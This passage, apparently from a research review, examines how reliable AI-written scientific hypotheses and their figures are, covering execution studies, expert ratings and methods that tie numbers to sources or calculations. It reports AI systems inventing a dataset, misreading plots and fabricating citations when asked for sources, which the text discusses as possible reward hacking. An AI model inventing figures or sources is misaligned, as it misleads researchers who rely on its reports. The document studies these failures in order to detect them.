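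Reviewers did catch some impractical plans from the text alone. One objected to a plan to train BLOOM further because a model with 176 billion parameters would need many graphics processors. A quick estimate supports the objection. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes in all, which would fill about 35 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

### What happened when experts carried out the ideas

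In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (presented at ICLR 2026), Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the rating study. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Twenty-four of the ideas came from the AI system and 19 from people. The researchers could change details such as the data sets, but not the proposed method. Each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper, which new reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

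| Measure (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Change | AI ideas, before | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | −0.01 | 5.78 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | +0.08 | 5.65 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness (expected, then observed) | 4.83 | −0.05 | 6.00 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | −0.63 | 5.38 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended with lower scores on each measure, but when the team counted each idea once, these final differences were small enough to be due to chance.

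Effectiveness is the measure closest to a predicted value, because it compares what reviewers expected with what the experiments found. The AI ideas' final score was 4.1, on a scale where 3 means that a method mostly does no better than existing ones and 5 means mixed results with very small gains.

Luck probably explains part of the drop. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.0, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the rating study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.8, slightly below their own group's 5.1. Each early score came from only two to four reviews, so an unusually high score would tend to fall in a second round of reviews even without an experiment. Measured from the group averages, effectiveness fell by about 1.4 points for AI ideas and 0.3 for human ones. The gap between those drops is smaller than the published one but in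 the same direction.

The early scores also barely predicted which ideas would work. The correlation between expected and observed effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. With so few projects, only a correlation above roughly 0.4 would be distinguishable from chance, so the reviewers may have had some skill that the study was too small to detect. Still, a laboratory could not rely on these scores to choose effective projects.

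### Promises that failed

Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers often scored them as if they would succeed. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that the outcome was hard to predict. In the same way, a reviewer could be excited about silk with a strength of 1.5 GPa because such a fibre would be valuable, without judging how likely the composite is to reach that strength.

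Once reviewers had results, they paid much more attention to weak experiments, missing comparisons, computing costs and whether the method would work elsewhere. The researchers who carried out the ideas had found other problems along the way. These examples all come from AI-written ideas:

| Idea | What the proposal promised | What people found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting* | A test on a named data set of ethical dilemmas | The data set did not exist |
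| *Entropy-Guided Prompt Mutation* | A comparison with a method called Monte Carlo dropout | The method needs access to a model's inner workings, which commercial models don't give |
| *Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting* | Ratings by native speakers and cultural experts | Too slow and costly; a language model gave the ratings instead |
| *Empathetic Cascading Networks* | A better way to prompt for empathy | No marked improvement over a basic prompt |
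| *Adaptive Contextual Pruning* | More relevant and concise long texts | About as good as existing methods, and expensive to run |

Only the last two problems needed an experiment to uncover. A search would have exposed the missing data set in minutes, and someone who knew how Monte Carlo dropout works could have rejected that comparison on reading it. The plan to use native speakers misjudged the resources needed, which was a common mistake. Six of the 24 AI ideas included human ratings that the researchers replaced with automatic ones, while none of the 19 human ideas did. The native speakers were a major reason for the high early excitement scores of *Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting*, so reviewers had given it credit for work that was never done. However, leaving out all six ideas barely changed the average drops in score.

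The paper on *Adaptive Contextual Pruning* also contains a misattributed number. Its method scored 27.24 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The text describes this as slightly higher than the 27.03 of a method that reads the whole document. In the paper's table, however, 27.03 belongs to a method that reads only part of the document, and the whole-document method scored 27.43, slightly higher than the paper's method. An experienced researcher ran this project, so people, like AI agents, can attach real values to the wrong experiment.

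Si and colleagues studied only prompting methods, using ideas from a 2024 model. Current models may write more careful plans, but reviewers will probably still find ideas hard to judge because they have to score them without seeing the results.

### Scientists rating ideas based on their own papers

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago study, covered far more fields. It started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's research question and background, leaving out the authors' hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses, and the team asked each paper's author to rate five of them from 1 to 9. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (about 6%) took part, and 5,259 of these supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings.

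The authors scored novelty, feasibility, the probability that the hypothesis was true, and their willingness to adopt it. Feasibility here means the extent to which someone could design a concrete experiment to test the idea, not whether a predicted value is attainable. By this definition, a hypothesis that predicts a silk fibre with a strength of 15 GPa would be highly feasible, because someone could test it by pulling the fibre until it broke.

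Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field. Social scientists gave the lowest scores for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse where researchers disagree about the basic concepts, because there is less consensus to imitate. Across all fields, an idea's rated probability of being true influenced experts' willingness to adopt it more than twice as much as its feasibility or novelty did.

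Scientists also gave higher ratings for probability and feasibility to ideas that resembled their own. On a similarity scale where 1 means an identical meaning, an increase of 0.1 was associated with a probability rating about a third of a point higher. This could be a bias in favour of familiar ideas, or it could be knowledge, because many of the scientists had already tested their own hypothesis on the same question and knew how it turned out. Nobody tested the AI's hypotheses as part of the study, so there is no way to tell which ratings were right.

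Models that reason at length before answering produced a wider range of ideas than those that don't. But every model was less likely than the human authors to propose a null hypothesis, which predicts no effect or no difference. This matters for the numbers because a model that rarely proposes a null hypothesis will nearly always predict a gain. For the silk composite, "1% pigment leaves the strength unchanged" is a reasonable hypothesis, but neither run of SciAgents proposed it.

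Bao and colleagues also had three models from 2025 rate the hypotheses. The models' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, so they accounted for no more than about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models mostly gave scores a little above the middle of the scale, while the scientists used all of it.

The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research depended heavily on how the team asked for its judgment. It picked the hypothesis that the scientist considered more feasible only 41% of the time when the team inferred its preference from two separate scores, presumably because the scores were often tied. When asked to compare the two hypotheses directly, it agreed with the scientist 59% of the time, though answers to direct comparisons were unstable when the team reworded the question. A small model that the team trained on the scientists'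 ratings reached 62% in both biology and social science. For comparison, two reviewers of conference papers agree about 61% of the time on which of two papers is better. *HypER* (2025) reports even weaker agreement on feasibility, with a rank correlation of −0.08 between experts and a model, but from only 15 hypotheses.

### What the ratings can show about figures

The execution study is good evidence that plausible AI-written proposals can get higher scores than their results justify, but the 1.9-point drop on a ten-point scale doesn't show how often a number in them was wrong. A reviewer could give a proposal 6 for expected effectiveness without checking any of its numbers, and the score could later fall to 4 because of a weak comparison or a costly method.

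No published study appears to have measured how often experts detect invented figures in AI-written hypotheses. The closest work, *Kosmos* (2025), tested an AI system that analyses data and writes reports on its findings. Scientists marked a sample of statements from the finished reports as supported, refuted or unsure. Judging individual statements is much closer to checking figures than giving an overall rating is, but the scientists could often repeat the analysis, which is impossible for an experiment that nobody has run. Their verdicts also served as the correct answers, so the exercise measured the system's accuracy, not the scientists' ability to spot errors.

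To measure how well experts spot invented numbers, researchers would need proposals in which they already knew which numbers were wrong. They could take proposals with well-sourced numbers, replace some of those numbers with invented ones of a similar size, and ask specialists to mark the ones they doubt. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as hits, since a reviewer who doubted every number would catch all the invented ones. Comparing a quick reading with one in which the specialists had time to search the literature would also be useful.

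Published papers give only indirect evidence of how carefully experts check numbers. Half of the psychology papers whose tests statcheck could read had at least one inconsistent *p*-value, although these papers had generally passed peer review. The reviewers evidently did not recompute the statistics or did not insist on corrections. They might check a forecast even less carefully, especially an exact one.

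### Too many fields and too little time

Even a willing expert knows only some of the relevant fields. The reviewers in the execution study rated their familiarity with the topic at 3.2 out of 5 on average, where 3 means having read several papers on it but published none, even though all the projects belonged to one branch of computer science. The silk proposal includes predictions about fibre strength, reflected light, bacteria and the energy used in manufacturing. Someone who tests fibres for a living could quickly judge the 1.5 GPa strength figure but might know no more than a layperson about whether heating makes up 48% of a silk factory's energy use.

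Reviewers' time is also limited. In the rating study, they spent about 32 minutes on each idea. The silk proposal contains at least 18 numbers, so a reviewer checking them all in that time would have less than two minutes for each, which is barely enough to find a paper and not enough to read its methods section. If each number took an hour to check, one proposal would take more than two working days, and a hundred similar proposals would take one person about a year.

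*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives a comparable estimate for reviewing the output of a large group of AI agents. At an assumed three working days for each of 53 items, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months. Software may not remove this work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) argues that checking claims in prose takes a lot of work for AI systems as well as people.

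It therefore makes sense to give each specialist a few figures from their own field instead of the whole proposal. As in blind checking, the specialist should estimate each figure before seeing the proposal's number. For the silk composite, a fibre scientist could estimate the strength of re-spun silkworm silk with and without 1% luteolin, and a process engineer could estimate how much of a silk factory's energy goes into hot water. If the fibre scientist gives the same strength for both fibres, the proposal needs a better reason to expect luteolin to strengthen the silk, even if both estimates are 1.5 GPa.

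## Can the system that writes the hypothesis be made to support its own numbers?

Checking every number in a proposal like the one for the silk composite can take days. It would go faster if the system that wrote the proposal gave a source or a calculation for each figure, because the checker wouldn't have to search for one. Several research teams have built systems that do part of this. Most help with figures that somebody has already measured, and only those that run calculations can support a predicted value.

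### Filtering hypotheses by their evidence

A system can write several hypotheses and keep the one whose reasoning has the most support. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, tested this in biomedicine. Their benchmark, TruthHypo, has 2,024 questions: 1,209 about a chemical and a gene, 547 about two genes, and 268 about a disease and a gene. For a chemical and a gene, the model has to decide whether the link is positive, negative or absent. The links come from papers too recent to be in the tested models' training data, and the team removed pairs that earlier papers had connected.

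The models answered from memory, or with extra material from older papers and from a knowledge graph built from such papers.

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with papers and graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 67.0% |

When given extra material, the smallest model scored slightly below the 41% it would have got by always choosing the most common answer for each type of pair. All four models are now old.

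The team's detector, KnowHD, splits the reasoning behind a hypothesis into individual claims. It searches the papers and the graph for each claim, and a language model judges whether the results fully support the claim. The hypothesis's groundedness score is the share of its claims that are fully supported.

Better-grounded hypotheses were more often right. On the chemical and gene questions, GPT-4o mini was right 61% of the time overall and 73% when groundedness was above 80%. When the model wrote five hypotheses per question and the team kept the best-grounded one, accuracy over all the questions rose from 59.9% to 63.4%. Choosing by groundedness worked only when the model had the extra material. When it answered from memory, this method was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 61.9% for taking the most common of its five answers.

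Xiong and colleagues also showed two experts 54 pairs of free-form hypotheses, with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis in each pair. The experts judged the well-grounded one more likely to be true 59% of the time. With so few pairs, and experts who agreed on 80% of them, this result could easily be due to chance.

TruthHypo tests relations and not magnitudes, so a model could correctly answer that a chemical increases a gene's activity and still be wrong about the size of the increase by a factor of ten. An average over claims can also hide an unsupported number. Suppose the silk proposal's reasoning came down to five claims: silk contains small protein crystals, dandelions contain luteolin, luteolin binds to some proteins, factories process silk in hot water, and the composite will have a strength of 1.5 GPa. If the literature supports the first four, groundedness is 80%,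 even though the only figure is unsupported. A detector used on numbers should therefore list the unsupported claims instead of reporting an average over all of them. Even then, it could find support only for baseline values and precedents.

### Tying a number to a record

A stricter design checks each number just before the reader sees it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes such a method, developed at the World Bank for chatbots that answer questions about official statistics. The database gives the chatbot a record for each value, with an identifier, the quantity, the country, the year and the unit. The language model must attach the identifier to any number it takes from a record. A separate program then looks up the record, compares its value with the model's number under a fixed rule, and marks the number as verified if they match. The model can't produce the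 mark by typing a tick, because only the program that displays the answer can add it.

In the worked example, a user asks for the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024. The record gives 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69%. The outcome depends on the rule:

| Number shown | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.69 | Exact match | Warning |
| 5.69 | Match after rounding to two decimals | Verified |
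| 5.7 | Match after rounding to one decimal | Verified |
| 5.74 | Match after rounding to one decimal | Verified |
| "About 6" | Within 10%, if the text has a word like "about" | Verified |
| 5.69 without an identifier | Any | No mark |

Only the first row is from Solatorio's demonstration, and the others follow from the rules. An exact match suits a drug dose, but here it would force the model to display fifteen digits, which is false precision. The rounding rule is too lenient because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. It accepts 5.74, since both that number and the recorded value round to 5.7. Rounding the recorded value to as many decimals as the text shows would catch this error.

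The program compares values and does not read the sentence around them. If the model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.69% and attached the Philippine record, the number would pass. A reader could discover the mistake by opening the record, but not from the mark alone. Solatorio proves that the program never marks a number that fails the rule, but gives no figures for how reliably models attach the identifiers.

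The method could support the silk proposal's baseline if someone first made a record such as "silkworm, single filament, gum removed, tensile strength, 0.61–0.69 GPa". It can't certify the predicted 1.5 GPa, because there is no measurement to put in a record. A record made from the proposal itself would only show that the system had copied its own guess correctly.

Solatorio's method doesn't yet handle values calculated from several records. *NumTrace* (2026), a paper on auditing AI financial analysts, does. For each calculated number, it records the formula and the exact place in a document where each input appears, so a program can repeat the calculation. A similar record for "2.3 times as strong as silkworm silk" would contain 1.5 / 0.65, with the 0.65 linked to a table of measured silks and the 1.5 linked to nothing. A reader could see immediately that the 1.5 lacked support.

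### Calculating the number

A predicted value needs a derivation, so some systems have the language model run a calculation instead of writing a figure from memory. Ghafarollahi and Buehler, who also built SciAgents, did this for metals in *Automating alloy design and discovery with physics-aware multimodal multiagent AI* (2025). Their AtomAgents system plans a study, chooses the inputs, and then runs simulations of individual atoms. People wrote the simulation scripts because the GPT-4 models of the time were bad at writing them.

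Such simulations are slow, so a second system, described in *Rapid and Automated Alloy Design* (2024), replaces many of them with a model trained to predict their results for alloys of niobium, molybdenum and tantalum. The model predicts properties including the Peierls barrier, the energy needed to move a dislocation (a line of misplaced atoms) from one stable position to the next. Metals bend when dislocations move, so a higher barrier generally means a stronger alloy.

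The team trained the model on 200 random arrangements of atoms for each of a set of compositions, and tested it on 50 arrangements for each of several new compositions. Its average error for single arrangements was 0.037 electronvolts. Its predictions of each composition's average barrier had an R² of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model takes seconds per composition, and the agents used it to map 231 of them.

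These errors measure how far the model is from the simulation, but the simulation has errors of its own. Its results depend on an interatomic potential, a formula for the forces between atoms. In one AtomAgents experiment, the agents simulated a dislocation in tungsten with two widely used potentials and got a compact core with one and a spread-out core with the other. Quantum-mechanical calculations support the compact core, and the core's shape strongly affects how the dislocation moves. An agent using the other potential could therefore run its simulation correctly and still report a figure that is wrong for real tungsten.

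A comparison with experiment exposes such errors. Ghafarollahi and Buehler had the agents put the predicted barriers into a theory of yield strength. According to the agents' own analysis, the results agreed with measurements for an alloy with 19% molybdenum but not for alloys with 5% or 25%. A model from the GPT-4 family made that comparison by looking at a plot, and the agents did not always read plots correctly. In another experiment, the agent reported that the barrier falls as niobium content rises, which contradicted the plotted data.

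Language models can also misinterpret a correct number. In an AtomAgents study of brittleness, the planning agent proposed classifying alloys with an index above 1.26 as ductile, when ductile alloys have an index below 1.26. Ghafarollahi and Buehler noticed and corrected the error, but a reader who checked only the calculated values would have missed it.

AIRI's *AlloyGraph Launches as Open-Source AI Platform* reports a figure closer to what an engineer needs. AlloyGraph combines trained models, physics estimates and recorded measurements. On 88 nickel alloys, its average error in yield strength was 80.6 MPa, perhaps a tenth of the strength of a typical alloy of this kind. AlloyGraph did better than a version of GPT-4.1 mini trained further for the task.

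The strictest design stops the language model from supplying any results. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) describes an assistant for engineers who make light sensors. Every predicted value must come from a separate, tested model. If the assistant has no tool for a question, it has to ask for the missing inputs. Each answer comes with a record of the tool, the inputs and the values returned. The record matters because a correct calculation with the wrong inputs would still give a misleading answer.

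A silk version could start with the rule of mixtures, which is much simpler than a simulation. If SciAgents had been required to use this rule, it would have reported about 1.01 GPa instead of 1.5 GPa, and its agents would have needed another calculation or a precedent to claim a higher value. No established theory seems to link pigment content to the strength of a silk fibre, so the right output for now may be "not calculated".

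### Retrieving design requirements

GraphAgents, from Buehler's laboratory, is designed to base more of a proposal on the literature than SciAgents did. Stewart, Hage and colleagues (2026) used it to look for replacements for PFAS, a family of very persistent synthetic chemicals, in medical tubing. One agent splits the task into questions, such as how strong the present material is. Another answers them from published text, and a third extracts the requirements. In one run, these included a tensile strength of 20–30 MPa, a friction coefficient of 0.1–0.3 and thermal stability at 250–400 °C.

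These figures describe existing materials, so they can serve as baselines or targets. The system also records which passage each link in its graph of PFAS research came from, which makes tracing easier. But retrieved values still need checking. In another run, the required friction coefficient was 0.03–0.091, which doesn't overlap with the first range.

The system also drops the numbers before it writes its hypothesis. To search for ideas, it matches each requirement to the nearest concept in a second graph, so "tensile strength at 20-30 MPa" becomes just "Tensile strength". The last agent must then list expected properties. For a composite of polylactic acid (a plant-based plastic), cellulose fibres and a thin coating, it predicted a strength of 55 MPa, a stiffness of 3.5 GPa and a melting point of 180 °C. The graph paths it cited as its reasoning, such as "microstructure affects mechanical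 properties", contain no numbers, so these values have no more support than those in the silk proposal.

The melting point also contradicts the requirements, because a tube that melts at 180 °C can't be stable at 250 °C. A program comparing the two lists would have caught this. Some predictions repeat across different materials, as they did in the two SciAgents runs. The system proposed 55 MPa again for a polyurethane composite, and a water contact angle of about 60° for all four materials in the paper's main examples.

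One of the four is a silk composite with titanium dioxide particles, for which the system predicted a strength of at least 50 MPa. This is one thirtieth of the 1.5 GPa that SciAgents predicted for silk with pigment. The two predictions may be consistent, because the new material is a cast film or tube and a strength of 1.5 GPa would need a fibre. The difference is another reason to specify the form of the silk along with its strength in a proposal.

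To find out which agents helped, the team ran the system with some of them removed. GPT-5 scored the outputs on six criteria, four of which appear here:

| Version | Source attribution | Use of outside information | Depth of reasoning | Novelty | Average of all six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.0 |
| No graph exploration | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 |
| No planner | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 5.8 |
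| Retrieval only | 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Language model alone | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3.0 |

Retrieval made most of the difference to source attribution, which rose from 1 to 5 when the model could search the PFAS papers. However, all the scores come from a single task, and a difference of one point could be noise. Source attribution measured how clearly and consistently the text referred to its sources, and none of the six criteria measured whether a figure was right.

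### Asking for a source, a derivation or a guess

The cheapest change is to the prompt. SciAgents' instructions called for numbers without asking where they came from. A better instruction might be:

> After each number, write SOURCE, DERIVATION or GUESS. For SOURCE, name one of the supplied documents and copy the sentence or table row that contains the value. For DERIVATION, give the formula and label every input the same way. For GUESS, give a range. Leave out any number the proposal doesn't need.

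For the silk proposal, honest answers would look something like this:

| Figure | Label | What the reader should check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional silk, 0.5–1.0 GPa | Source | The species, treatment and form of the silk |
| Composite, up to 1.5 GPa | Guess | Whether the range includes no gain at all |
| 30% less energy | Guess, or a derivation from the share of energy used for heating | The source for that share |
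| Lithium bromide at 60 °C for four hours | Source | The clash with the proposal's 50 °C limit |

Nobody appears to have tested this exact instruction on hypotheses. The nearest evidence is about citations, and it suggests the instruction could backfire. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and others had been trained further to act as assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased the share of invented ones from the assistants, but not from the original base models. The effect of the request differed between the two groups by 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 after Naboulsi added three more models. Asking for a longer answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain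 the increase.

A demand for sources can therefore produce invented sources as well as invented numbers. Letting models answer "guess" should help, although the models Naboulsi studied almost never declined when allowed to. Stronger models may decline more often. Naboulsi cites an experiment with leading models from 2026 in which instructions that discouraged shortcuts and allowed abstention raised the abstention rate from 0% to 27.3%. Counting labels would be a poor way to score the result, because it would reward a model for inventing sources.

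The instruction above limits sources to supplied documents for this reason. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) recommends linking each claim to its source through data that a program can check, because a model can fabricate a source written as ordinary text. Each tag in *ScientistOne* does this by pointing to a line in an existing log. Of the 12 numbers that failed its check, at most four were real mismatches, and most of the others were false alarms, such as the "80GB" in the name of a graphics processor. Models can still omit tags or point them to the wrong sentence. *GenProve* (2026) lists both among the typical errors of models trained to label their sentences as quotation or inference.

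A model can also take a number from memory and cite a supplied document for it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested for this by replacing a fact in the supplied text with a false one and asking again. If the answer doesn't change, the model wasn't relying on the text. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory. Software that judged whether the cited passage implied the claim did no better than chance at detecting these cases.

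If a model takes a baseline value from memory but cites a supplied document, this matters mainly when the two disagree, because otherwise the citation still leads the reader to the right figure. An easy test is to change 0.65 GPa to 0.85 GPa in the supplied passage on silk and run the request again. If the proposal still gives 0.65 GPa and cites the passage, its other citations need checking by hand.

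Derivations carry a similar risk. A model that has already written "1.5 GPa" can easily work backwards, for example by starting with silk at 1.0 GPa and multiplying by "a typical reinforcement factor of 1.5". The arithmetic is correct, but the factor is just the original guess in another form. Requiring a label for every input exposes this, because the factor would need its own source. It also helps if the model chooses the formula and inputs before a program calculates the result, because the model then has no figure to work back from.
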